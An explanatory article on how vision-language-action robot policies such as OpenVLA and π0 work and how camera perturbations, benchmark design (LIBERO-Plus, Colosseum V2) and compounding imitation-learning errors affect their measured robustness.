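# Vision-language-action robot policies under visual perturbations and degraded camera input

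## From camera image to robot motion

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the plate on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot, usually an arm with a gripper. The images are the network's main source of information about where things are, so a change in them can cause the robot to move incorrectly. A visual perturbation is any change to what the camera sees or records that leaves the task itself unchanged. For example, if someone bumps the tripod, the sun goes down, or grease gets on the lens, the gripper may miss the plate even though the plate and stove haven't moved.

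VLA policies are moving from laboratories into factories. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced one that controls full humanoids. Its successor followed on 10 November, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable. Humanoids running the new model sorted loose metal brackets into containers at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany with a 96% success rate, or one failure in 25, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The project is still a proof of concept.

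Some robots use a second model to direct the policy: a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text. Google's version plans the steps of a task, and a VLA policy then carries them out (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). General-purpose vision-language models can also control an arm without a VLA policy, but so far they do it badly. In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, the best model that Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested completed 5.5% of its simulated kitchen tasks.

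### One control cycle

Two much-tested policies show how the parts fit together. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open-source policy from Stanford, Berkeley and several partners. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes π0 ("pi-zero"), a policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

A cycle begins with the camera images. OpenVLA receives one image from a third-person camera, which stands beside the robot and covers the whole workspace. π0 receives two or three images, usually including one from a wrist camera, which sits on the arm near the gripper and moves with it.

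Software then shrinks the picture. OpenVLA works with 224 × 224 pixels, far fewer than a phone camera delivers. Its developers also tried 384 × 384, but this made no difference to performance and training took three times as long, so they went back to the smaller size. The network cuts the picture into a 16 × 16 grid of 256 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. If the picture spans one metre of table, a pixel covers about 4.5 millimetres and a patch about 6 centimetres, so a coffee mug takes up a handful of patches and there isn't much detail to lose.

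The vision encoder, a neural network, then turns each patch into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains. OpenVLA runs two encoders side by side. SigLIP contributes mostly information about what things are, and DINOv2 adds finer information about where they are. Both were trained on enormous image collections before being used for robots. OpenVLA's developers had to continue training them on robot data because freezing them didn't work well. They think the original features probably lacked the fine spatial detail that precise control needs. Freezing the encoders should preserve whatever robustness they gained from the earlier images, but the further training adapts them to the particular cameras and rooms in the robot data.

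A small connecting network converts the feature vectors into the format that a language model uses for words. The language model then treats the patches and the words of the instruction as one long sequence, and it can relate the word "plate" to the patches where the plate is. OpenVLA's language model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Most current policies build on smaller models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters for the vision and language parts combined, according to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026).

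π0 receives one more input, the angles of the robot's joints. This is proprioception: the robot's own readings of its joint positions and gripper state. The original OpenVLA has no such input. It has no memory of earlier pictures either, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out, so everything it has to go on, including the position of its own gripper, must come out of a single current image. With joint readings a policy still has the arm's position when the picture goes black. It doesn't have the mug's.

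The last part of the network, the action head, outputs the robot's actions. OpenVLA represents each action as seven numbers, which specify small changes in the gripper's position and orientation and whether it opens or closes. π0 predicts a sequence of 50 future actions at once, called an action chunk. The robot executes some or all of them before a new camera image affects its motion. The arm's controller converts each action into motor forces without using camera images.

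Then the cameras deliver new pictures and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this closed-loop control, because the result of each movement feeds into the choice of the next one. If the gripper has drifted a centimetre to the left, the next picture shows it there and the next action can correct for it. OpenVLA runs this loop about six times a second on a good consumer graphics card. π0 can send its robot up to 50 commands a second, but at that rate one chunk covers a full second of motion. An arm that executed the whole chunk would move for that second based on a single set of pictures, whatever their quality. Errors can also compound, because a wrong movement leads to a picture less like those in the training data.

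### Two kinds of action head

A language model produces text by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a fixed vocabulary. OpenVLA produces movements in the same way. For each of the seven numbers, it divides the range that covers the middle 98% of the training data into 256 equal bins. If recorded sideways movements mostly lie between 2 centimetres left and 2 centimetres right, for example, one bin is about 0.16 millimetres wide. OpenVLA replaces the 256 least-used tokens in the language model's vocabulary with one token for each bin. The model outputs seven of these tokens, and simple software converts them into a movement. As with text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one in the recorded action.

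π0 uses flow matching instead, a relative of the diffusion method behind many image generators. Its head starts from random numbers and shifts them, in several steps, until they form a plausible action chunk. To train it, a program takes a recorded chunk *A* and some random noise *ε*, picks a value *τ* between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

*x* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*

The network receives the mixture *x* together with the images, instruction and joint angles, and is trained to output the direction from the noise to the recorded action, *A* − *ε*. (Black and colleagues print this difference as *ε* − *A*, which doesn't fit their update rule.) The training loss is the squared distance between the network's output and *A* − *ε*. When the robot is in use, there is no recorded action, so the head starts with pure noise and takes ten steps, each time adding a tenth of the direction that the network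 outputs. If one joint's value starts at −0.2 and the right value is 0.8, the ideal direction is +1.0, and ten steps of 0.1 bring the value to 0.8.

Robot policies use flow matching or diffusion because people do the same task in different ways, as *ACG* (2025) notes. One demonstrator reaches round the left side of a bottle and another round the right. A network trained to give a single best guess under a squared-error loss would average the two and hit the bottle. A flow-matching head can produce either path, depending on the noise it starts from. Running the action head repeatedly adds delay between picture and movement, which *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) sets out to reduce. The ten steps also give no protection against a bad picture. π0 processes its images once per chunk and reuses the result at every step, so an error in the image features pushes all ten steps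 the same way.

Newer designs mix the two approaches. π0's successors π0.5 and π0.6 still generate movements by flow matching, but π0.6 also learns to predict action tokens during training, as *π*0.6* (2025) describes. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) presents OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that drops the action tokens and has a small network output continuous numbers directly.

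The evidence conflicts on which type of action head copes better with bad images, and the head is probably not the main factor in robustness. π0-FAST is a version of π0 with the same vision-language model, but it outputs tokens instead of continuous actions. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu et al., 2025) found π0 ahead of π0-FAST by 5.1% over a mixed set of perturbations and took this as a sign that the continuous head helps. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) found π0-FAST far ahead when the camera's viewpoint changed.

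### Learning from demonstrations

VLA policies learn mostly by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, joint readings and commands. Training then adjusts the network until, given those images, it outputs roughly the commands the person gave. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 such demonstrations and went through its training data 27 times. Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of robot data, including their own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups, then trained their policy further on smaller, carefully chosen sets for difficult jobs such as folding laundry.

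Imitation learning in this form scores the network only on how closely it matches the demonstrator, not on whether it finishes the task or handles situations missing from the demonstrations. If the camera stood in the same spot in every recording, the network could learn a rule such as "when the mug appears in this patch, reach this far to the left". Training wouldn't penalise this rule, because it is correct on the training data, but it fails as soon as someone moves the camera. This is an example of distribution shift, in which the data a model meets in use differs from the data it learned from.

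Skilled operators seldom make mistakes, so their demonstrations also contain few examples of recovering from them. Black and colleagues note this, and it is one reason they train first on a large, messier collection and then on a polished one. A robot with a blurred camera will miss its grasp more often than the demonstrators did, so it needs those examples of recovery.

### The LIBERO tasks

Researchers usually test VLA policies on LIBERO, a simulated set of 40 tabletop tasks for a single arm with seven joints. The tasks come in four groups of ten. One group varies the objects' positions, another varies the objects themselves, a third varies the goal, and the last contains longer tasks with several steps. Developers typically fine-tune a policy on demonstrations from these same scenes and then run it on each task many times. A rollout is one attempt, from the start to success or the time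 limit, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task.

Scores on the unaltered LIBERO tasks are high. Of the ten published policies and variants that Fei and colleagues tested, the original OpenVLA scored lowest, at 76.5%, while π0 reached 94.2% and the best version of OpenVLA-OFT reached 97.6%. But the standard test keeps the camera and lighting as they were in the demonstrations, so these scores measure performance only on familiar images. Fei and colleagues therefore built LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered LIBERO tasks.

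### Where perturbations enter

A picture can go wrong at several places between the table and the network, and it helps to sort perturbations by the place.

The first source of perturbation is the scene. Someone may dim the lamps, spread a patterned cloth on the table, or place a box in front of the mug. The camera still records the changed surroundings accurately. Dim light usually affects every camera on the robot at once, so a second camera may not help.

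The camera's pose can also change. After a knock to the tripod, the image is still sharp and well lit, but every object appears in a different part of it. This is a viewpoint shift, a change in the camera's position, direction or field of view relative to training. OpenVLA's developers see it as a drawback that some rival methods need calibrated cameras, meaning cameras whose exact position and optics are known to the software. Working without calibration is convenient, but the policy then receives no input specifying where its camera is.

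Lens and sensor faults damage the picture itself. Low light produces grainy noise, fast motion produces blur, dirt covers part of the view, and individual pixels fail. These image corruptions often affect one camera and not the others.

Finally, the frames have to reach the computer. A frame can arrive late, repeatedly, or not at all. A frozen frame may have no visible defects but show the table as it was two seconds ago, and a policy that receives a single image with no history has no earlier frame to compare it with.

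These boundaries are not sharp. Dimming the lamps changes the scene and also makes the sensor noisier. Test designers make the boundaries less clear still. Guo and colleagues, who sort 17 perturbations by whether they affect observations, surroundings, instructions or actions, count rotating and shifting the finished image as camera errors. Rotating the image reasonably approximates a camera that has rolled about its viewing axis. But shifting pixels cannot reproduce the view from a camera that has moved half a metre to the side, which shows other faces of the objects and hides things that were visible before.

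All of these perturbations occur naturally, unlike adversarial perturbations, which are designed to make the robot fail. An attacker with access to the network can calculate how each pixel affects the policy's error, change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trim the changes to stay under a set limit, and repeat. Guo and colleagues use this procedure during training to find the most damaging noise, but they apply it to the recorded actions instead of the images. Random noise of the same strength is far milder because its many small changes point in all directions and largely cancel out.

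Natural perturbations and attacks need different measurements. Robustness to natural perturbations is usually measured by the robot's average success rate over many lighting changes or blurs drawn from a realistic range. For an attack, what matters is the worst case within the attacker's limit, which can be poor even when the average is good. The focus here is on natural perturbations, and on how often an ordinary bad picture leads to a failed or dangerous movement.

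## How robustness tests are built and what their scores mean

Many papers from 2026 measure robustness with LIBERO-Plus. Each of its tasks changes one of seven factors in a LIBERO task: the layout of the objects, the viewpoint of the third-person camera, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, or the image quality. Most factors have several components. The camera, for example, can move back to as much as twice its original distance, travel around the scene on a sphere, or turn in place by 2 to 10 degrees. Fei and colleagues count 21 components, although their appendix describes only 20.

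The names of the factors can mislead. "Sensor noise" consists of three kinds of blur, fog, and the distortion from looking through textured glass, with no grain or dead pixels. Of the benchmark's 10,030 tasks, 3,087 make non-visual changes, to the starting pose or the instruction, so a policy can gain several points on the total without getting better at handling bad images.

### Filtering and difficulty levels

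A program first generated 500 variants for each factor in each of the four LIBERO task groups, for a total of 14,000 candidates. Fei and colleagues then ran several existing policies on them and removed the tasks that all or a large majority of the policies solved, to avoid a test on which every policy scores close to 100%. They also balanced the mix of components in the remaining tasks, which left 10,030.

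This kind of filtering lowers scores. Suppose a policy solves 70% of the candidate tasks, or 9,800. If those include all 3,970 discarded tasks, the policy has solved 5,830 of the remaining 10,030, and its score drops to 58% even though the policy hasn't changed. A LIBERO-Plus total therefore doesn't measure the chance that a policy copes with a randomly chosen change of scene, because many of the easy changes are missing. The filter also slightly disadvantages the policies used in the filtering, because most of them had solved every discarded task, whereas a newer policy might have failed some.

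The filter also changed how much each factor counts toward the total score. Each factor began with 2,000 candidates, but 1,599 remained for camera viewpoints and only 1,142 for lighting, presumably because more of the lighting variants were easy. The total score is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks, so camera viewpoints count 1.4 times as much as lighting.

Fei and colleagues then sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels, using four reference policies: OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA, a policy that learns part of its skill from video. All four solved the tasks at Level 1, exactly three solved those at Level 2, and so on down to Level 5, which none of them solved. So the level describes what four particular policies could do, not how strong the perturbation is. A badly blurred task sits at Level 1 if all four happened to solve it. (Confusingly, the paper also uses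 L1 to L5 for the strength of the blur.)

The reference policies score 100% at Level 1 and 0% at Level 5 by definition, so their decline from level to level isn't a finding. For newer policies, the levels track difficulty only loosely. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) solved 80.4% of the tasks at Level 1 and 53.3% at Level 5. If the levels truly measured difficulty, a policy no better than the reference policies would score close to zero at Level 5.

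### The two sets of results

The LIBERO-Plus paper contains two results tables with almost the same columns. The first covers an initial analysis of ten policies and variants and gives no totals. The second covers the final, filtered benchmark. The table below compares their results for five of the policies, in percent. Its middle column is the unweighted average of the seven factor scores in the first analysis.

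| Policy | Unaltered LIBERO | First analysis, average of factors | Final benchmark, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 16.1 | 15.6 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 46.4 | 42.9 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 55.9 | 53.6 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 63.0 | 61.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 72.9 | 69.6 |

Success on the unaltered tasks poorly predicts success on the others. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT differ by 2 points on the unaltered tasks but by 27 points on the final benchmark.

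Overall scores fall by less than 4 points from the first analysis to the second, far less than in the worst case worked out above. Scores for single factors change more, and they both rise and fall. Under changed lighting, a policy called NORA scored 31.0% in the first analysis and 45.7% in the second. A score can rise like this if the filter discards tasks that NORA failed and most other policies solved, or if the mix of components changes. Either way, factor scores from the two tables aren't comparable.

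### Two perturbations at once

Each LIBERO-Plus task changes a single factor, but a real workshop may have both a misplaced camera and a covered bench. To see how perturbations combine, Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT under six kinds of perturbation, alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 rollouts each.

Let *s*₀₀ be the success rate with neither perturbation, *s*₁₀ and *s*₀₁ the rates with only the first or only the second, and *s*₁₁ the rate with both. Dividing each rate by the sum *S* of all four gives the shares *p*₀₀, *p*₁₀, *p*₀₁ and *p*₁₁ of all successes. The paper's measure, the compositionality gap, is the covariance of the two perturbations among the successful rollouts:

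Δ = *p*₁₁ − (*p*₁₀ + *p*₁₁)(*p*₀₁ + *p*₁₁)

Because the four shares add up to 1, this simplifies to

Δ = (*s*₀₀*s*₁₁ − *s*₁₀*s*₀₁) / *S*²

The gap is zero when the second perturbation reduces the success rate by the same proportion whether or not the first is present. A negative gap means the second perturbation reduces it by a larger proportion when the first is present.

Take a moved camera and a blurred or foggy image. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57.3% of rollouts with the moved camera and in 71.5% with the degraded image. Its rate on unaltered tasks was 97.1%, so the degraded image on its own preserved 71.5/97.1, or 73.6%, of the successes. If it did the same with the camera moved, the robot would succeed in 0.736 × 57.3 = 42.2% of rollouts. It succeeded in 36.7%. In the formula, *S* is 2.626 and

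Δ = (0.971 × 0.367 − 0.573 × 0.715) / 2.626² ≈ −0.008

which looks negligible but stands for a shortfall of 5.5 percentage points. The worst pair was a moved camera with a new background, where the same calculation predicts 50.6% and the robot managed 37.7%.

All 15 gaps are negative. Twelve are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and five remain so after a strict correction for running 15 tests. The result is stronger than it looks, because differences in task difficulty alone would push the joint success rate above the independent prediction. If the policy succeeds at a task with a moved camera, the task is more likely to be an easy one, so the policy is also more likely to succeed at it with blur. The experiment covers only one policy, but it's a good reason not to estimate performance in a messy workshop by multiplying single-factor scores.

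### Other tests and conflicting rankings

LIBERO-Plus runs thousands of different variants once each, whereas *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) repeats every combination of task and perturbation 200 times. Its 28 simulated tasks, for one or two arms, include hammering a nail and threading. Of its 19 perturbations, 11 are visual: colours and textures of objects, table and background, the colour of the light, distracting objects, and the camera's pose. Four affect the instruction, three affect the size or position of objects, and the last applies everything at once. The benchmark does not include blur or pixel noise.

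The tasks are much harder than LIBERO's. π0.5, the successor to π0, completed 21.2% of unaltered rollouts with one arm and 12.6% with two. ACT, a much smaller policy that Morgan and colleagues trained from scratch, completed 29.2% and 44.5%. Low baselines make robustness hard to measure, since a policy that succeeds 12.6% of the time can't lose more than 12.6 points. Morgan and colleagues therefore average the effect of perturbations only over tasks with a baseline of at least 10%. By that measure, visual changes hurt π0.5 far less than ACT, even though π0.5 completed fewer unaltered rollouts.

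The RobustVLA evaluation by Guo and colleagues applies 17 perturbations to the original LIBERO tasks: six to the images, five to the robot's actions, three to the surroundings and three to the instruction. The overall score is a plain average of the 17, so the action perturbations account for 29% of it. The image perturbations include random noise and dead pixels, which LIBERO-Plus lacks. None of the 17 moves the camera in the scene or changes the arm's starting pose.

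The RobustVLA evaluation ranks π0 above π0-FAST, while the LIBERO-Plus totals put π0-FAST ahead, at 61.6% against 53.6%. Most of this conflict arises because the RobustVLA evaluation leaves out two factors on which π0 did very badly in LIBERO-Plus. π0 scored 13.8% with moved cameras and 6.0% with changed starting poses, against 65.1% and 21.6% for π0-FAST. Without those two factors, and with the other five weighted by their number of tasks, π0 leads in LIBERO-Plus by 73.6% to 69.8%, so the tests agree fairly well on what they both measure.

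Even the low camera score may not be a property of π0 itself. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists two LIBERO-Plus results for π0, the original 53.6% and a rerun at 69.4%. In the rerun, π0 scored 61.0% with moved cameras, more than four times its original rate. Such a large gap between runs of the same design probably comes from different checkpoints (saved states of the trained network) or settings. With the rerun, π0 overtakes π0-FAST on the total as well. Neither ranking is therefore strong evidence about which type of action head is more robust.

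### Scores in late 2026

*ΔWAM*, published in October 2026, reports the highest total in its comparison, 87.8%, for its own policy, which also learns to predict how the scene will change. π0.5 is second at 85.7%. But the paper describes the total as successes divided by tasks, and its policy's seven factor scores, weighted by the official task counts, give about 82.8% instead of 87.8%. The same calculation reproduces π0.5's total almost exactly, so if the factor scores are right, π0.5 has the higher total.

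When comparing policies, training data matter as much as total scores. Some developers fine-tune only on standard LIBERO demonstrations, so the policy sees none of the perturbations during fine-tuning, and papers call this zero-shot testing. Others also train on altered scenes, as Fei and colleagues did when they raised a version of OpenVLA-OFT from 67.9% to 79.5%. Such a score measures how well a policy handles kinds of change it has been trained for, so it is not directly comparable with a zero-shot score. *ΔWAM* describes its fine-tuning data as "the official demonstrations", which could mean the standard set or one that includes altered scenes.

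Among policies trained without perturbed scenes, the one in *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) has a reported score of 82.5%. A version of ABot-M0 reached 80.0% in a run that Ma, Chen and colleagues audited task by task in *RoboSeed* (2026). *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports 72.7%. In *DIVA* (2026), Feng, Sun and colleagues reached 72.6% by adding a module to OpenVLA-OFT that weakens the parts of the image irrelevant to the task. *Leap-VLA* reports 69.2%. The best of these policies now beat the one that Fei and colleagues trained on perturbed scenes in 2025.

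Moved cameras are still a weak point for most policies, often together with changed starting poses. π0.5, ABot-M0 in the audited run and *MachEmbodied-U0* all score lowest on these two factors. *Leap-VLA* handles moved cameras relatively well but does badly with changes in lighting and background. *ΔWAM*'s policy does worst on object layout. Policies with total scores near 70% can therefore fail under quite different conditions.

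A strong total also may not carry over to other robots. *ΔWAM* reports that π0.5 drops to 58.6% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven factors to two-armed tasks. Part of the drop is due to harder tasks, since π0.5 completes only 78.4% of them when they are unaltered.

Before comparing totals from different papers, it's worth checking how each one came about:

- *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) averages the seven factor scores without weighting them. This gives ABot-M0 81.6%, where the pooled figure in *ΔWAM* is 80.5%.
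- *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) runs its own policies on a 15% sample of 1,506 tasks but takes rival scores from the full benchmark.
- *ELMO* (2026) points out that the instruction field can contain leftovers from file names, such as camera identifiers. Unless the tester removes them, a supposedly visual test also changes the text.

*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) cautions that the baseline scores it lists may come from different protocols. Few papers include this warning. A lead of 1 or 2 points over a score copied from another paper is weak evidence that a policy is better.

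### How much of a score is chance

A success rate is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. If a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, its true success rate could easily be 60% or 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for this situation, gives the plausible range. With observed rate *p*, number of trials *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

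If a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is roughly 49% to 94%, so two policies that score 6 and 8 out of 10 may be equally good. With 200 rollouts, as in *Colosseum V2*, the interval for an observed 80% is 74% to 85%. With all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks, the margin is less than 1 point either way, but it is still more than 2 points for a factor with about 1,100 tasks.

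The last two figures are somewhat optimistic, because the formula assumes independent tasks and the LIBERO-Plus variants are all based on the same 40. A policy that has trouble grasping one bowl may fail hundreds of variants. Adding more variants of these tasks also doesn't measure how well the policy would do on a new one.

The policy also adds randomness to the scores. Many action heads start from random numbers, so the same task can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a benchmark that runs every variant once can't measure this variation. In their audit, Ma and colleagues found duplicate records for 101 tasks, three of which had conflicting outcomes. This randomness hardly affects a total of 8,027 successes, but it can change the result for a single variant.

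Some papers repeat the whole test with different random seeds. Feng and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.43 points over five seeds, so their 3-point gain over the published OpenVLA-OFT score is unlikely to come from chance variation in the rollouts. Scores can differ by more between separate training runs. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) trained π0.5 afresh and tested it on the unaltered LIBERO tasks with ten seeds. It scored 95.2% on the group of long tasks, with a standard error of 0.14 points, compared with the official 92.4%.

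Running two policies on identical tasks makes a difference between them easier to detect with the same number of rollouts. In one comparison in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, the new policy solved 71 moved-camera tasks that the baseline failed, and the baseline solved 9 that the new policy failed. Tasks that both solved or both failed can be ignored. If the policies were equally good, the other 80 should split about evenly, and a split of 71 to 9 is far too uneven to be explained by chance.

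### Simulation and real robots

Simulation makes it practical to test a policy from 1,599 camera positions, because nobody has to move a real camera and reset the table each time. But the simulator in *Colosseum V2* handles only rigid objects, as Morgan and colleagues acknowledge. It has no cloth and doesn't fully capture uncertain friction, parts that give under pressure, or surfaces that stick and then slip. These omissions matter for visual robustness too, because a gripper that arrives slightly off target may still grasp a simulated mug but fail to grasp a real one.

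The images are also simplified. LIBERO-Plus applies motion blur as a filter in a random direction, whereas real blur depends on how fast the arm or object is moving. A plain success rate also does not distinguish a harmless timeout from a smashed glass.

Morgan and colleagues checked their simulator against hardware by recreating five single-arm tasks under seven conditions, one of them unperturbed, with 20 real trials for each of the 35 combinations. Simulated success rates accounted for about half of the variation in the real ones (*R*² = 0.49). The best-fitting line was

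simulated rate = 0.86 × real rate + 15.1

so a task that succeeds 40% of the time on the real robot would be expected to succeed about 50% of the time in simulation. Agreement on relative robustness was better. After dividing each rate by the rate for the same task without perturbation, simulation and hardware differed by 12.3 percentage points on average.

That is good enough to separate a mild perturbation from a severe one, but not to rank two policies a few points apart. The comparison also used only ACT. None of the seven conditions moved the camera or degraded the image, so the experiment did not test agreement with real robots for the visual factor on which policies most often do badly.

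Other real-robot tests are mostly smaller. Guo and colleagues ran 10 trials per task for each type of disturbance, and Feng and colleagues ran 25 for each task and condition. *ΔWAM* used three, and three successes out of three are still compatible with a true success rate of 44%.

Fei and colleagues tested their perturbations on a real robot that picked up cookies. Its success rate fell by 40 percentage points with a new background and by the same amount with a moved camera. In simulation, changing the background had been among the milder perturbations for most of the policies they tested. The real-robot percentages are consistent with 15 rollouts per factor, which is too few to tell whether this difference is due to chance or a real tablecloth is harder for a policy than a simulated one.

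## How an error in the image becomes a growing error in motion

A bad image can lead to a failed task through the control loop. Suppose the gripper is coming down on a mug when sunlight reflects off the table into the camera for half a second.

The glare shifts the features of a few patches, which changes the predicted action, and the gripper comes down 2 centimetres too far to the left. It hits the rim and tips the mug over. By then the glare is gone and the image is clear, but it shows a gripper beside a mug lying on its side. No demonstration contains that scene, so the next action may well be wrong too.

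The size of the change in the features is a poor guide to the size of the movement error. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered instructions instead of images. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy, reversing words such as "left" and "right" barely changed the overall geometry of the features in the action module but had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement. This mismatch was not clear in π0.5. If the same is true of altered images, a small change in the features could still send the arm in the wrong direction.

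Whether the error then grows depends on the steps that follow. Let *d* be the gripper's distance from where the demonstrator would have had it, *e* the new error that each step adds, and *c* the share of the old error that remains after the next action. Then

*d*ₜ₊₁ = *c* *d*ₜ + *e*

Suppose each step adds an error *e* of 1 millimetre. With *c* = 0.8, the policy removes a fifth of the old error at each step, and the total levels off at 5 millimetres. With *c* = 1, it corrects nothing and is 10 centimetres off after 100 steps. With *c* = 1.05, its corrections increase the old error by 5% each step, and it is 5 centimetres off after about 26 steps. A bad image can raise *e*, because the policy misjudges where the mug is, and also *c*, because the policy can no longer tell that the gripper has drifted.

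### The classic bound

Ross and Bagnell derived an upper bound in 2010 on how bad this can get for behaviour cloning, the plain imitation learning described earlier. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the result. An action counts as a mistake if it differs from the demonstrator's, and *ε* is the policy's average chance of a mistake in the situations the demonstrator encounters. If a task has *T* steps and each costs between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most *εT*².

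The bound grows with the square of *T* because the robot has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake it may spend up to *T* more steps in situations the demonstrations don't cover. Its error rate there has no guaranteed limit, so the bound counts every remaining step as a mistake. Some problems reach this worst case, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions.

Ross and colleagues also prove a much better bound, *uTε*, where *ε* is now the mistake rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, and *u* is the most loss that a single wrong action can add if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If the demonstrator could recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to *T*. If the wrong action smashes the glass, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is then no better than the earlier one.

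Behaviour cloning doesn't ensure that a policy makes few mistakes in the situations its own actions lead to. Ross and colleagues therefore proposed DAgger, in which the policy runs, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the policy is trained again on the enlarged dataset.

Suppose a degraded camera raises the chance of a mistake from 0.2% to 1% per step in a 100-step task. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a run without any falls from 82% (0.998¹⁰⁰) to 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). If the first mistake ruins the rest of the run, the robot loses an average of 9.5 steps with the good camera and 37 with the degraded one. If it recovers from each mistake within five steps, it loses about 1 and 5 steps, respectively. The quadratic bound gives 20 and 100 steps, so it is uninformative for the degraded camera, where it equals the length of the task.

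Although the theorem does not involve cameras, it applies to a camera fault that is present from the start. A policy that receives images through a dirty lens is a worse policy with its own *ε*, which must be measured on images taken through that lens, not on clean recordings.

### Continuous actions and action chunks

Counting the steps where a policy's action differs from the demonstrator's works badly for robot arms. π0 outputs continuous numbers that never match the demonstrator's exactly, so every step would count as a mistake. OpenVLA's action tokens can match, but choosing a neighbouring bin, a fraction of a millimetre away, would count as much as swinging the arm in the wrong direction. Theorists therefore measure the distance between the two actions, and under this measure the worst-case accumulation of error is greater.

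*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in stable systems, where disturbances die out quickly by themselves, and with a smooth, predictable expert. The proof uses two systems that the demonstrations don't distinguish well enough for the learner to identify which one it is controlling. A correction that steadies one of them destabilises the other. In the paper's simulation, sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because the system settled down if left alone. In the notation above, the policies' corrections had pushed *c* above 1.

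The result applies to policies that map the current state smoothly to an action, with at most random noise of a fixed kind added. It doesn't rule out better behaviour from policies that commit to several actions at once, or from policies whose randomness depends strongly on the state, as it can in diffusion models. Demonstrations that cover enough variation also avoid the problem. In unstable systems, no method that learns only from ordinary expert demonstrations can always prevent errors from growing exponentially.

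Action chunks are the most common of these remedies. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. They argue that a robot arm usually meets this condition, because a fast low-level controller keeps pulling the gripper towards the commanded position. That controller does not stabilise loose objects, such as a mug that has started to roll. For systems without this stability, they recommend adding noise to the expert's movements during recording, so that the demonstrations include recoveries.

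Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that action chunking helps mostly for reasons other than reducing the number of decisions, even though a policy choosing chunks of ten actions makes a tenth as many. They trained diffusion policies on LIBERO and compared chunking with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an image several steps old. On the long tasks, the success rate was 19.8% for choosing single actions from the current image, 88.7% for chunking, and 86.8% for the delayed policy, which made as many decisions as the single-action policy.

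They argue that using an older picture helps because the robot had drifted less when the camera took it, so the picture looks more like the demonstrations. In their worst-case analysis, the error over *H* steps grows like 2ᴴ for single actions and like (*k* + 1)^(*H*/*k*) for chunks or delays of *k* steps. For 100 steps and *k* = 10, that is a factor of about 10³⁰ for single actions and 3 × 10¹⁰ for chunks or delays. Neither factor is a realistic prediction for an arm with a one-metre reach. For robots that move to absolute positions, the error grows much more slowly, in proportion to *H*² for single actions and *H*²/*k* for chunks or delays.

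Drift only partly explains why action chunks help. Human demonstrators also pause, for instance before pulling a drawer, and a policy that sees only the present moment can't tell how long the pause has lasted. On some tasks outside LIBERO, chunks also clearly outperform delayed policies, which Lazzati and colleagues attribute to an averaging effect.

None of this protects a robot whose camera has been faulty from the start. An older picture helps with accumulated drift, but if the lens was already dirty ten steps ago, that picture is degraded too. Executing a chunk of actions based on a single bad frame causes other problems, which fit better in the discussion of late and frozen images.

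### How much action error a policy tolerates

Guo and colleagues measured the last part of the chain directly by adding noise to π0's actions while leaving the images unchanged. Noise of 0.05, or 2.5% of the action range, cut its success rate on LIBERO from 96.0% to 52.4%. At 0.1, or 5% of the range, π0 failed completely.

Steady errors did more harm than fluctuating ones. A constant offset of 0.03 in every action reduced the success rate to 23.0%, whereas random noise spread evenly between −0.04 and 0.04 reduced it to 63.5%. Much of the difference arises because the offset adds up to 3 units over 100 uncorrected steps, while the random errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.23.

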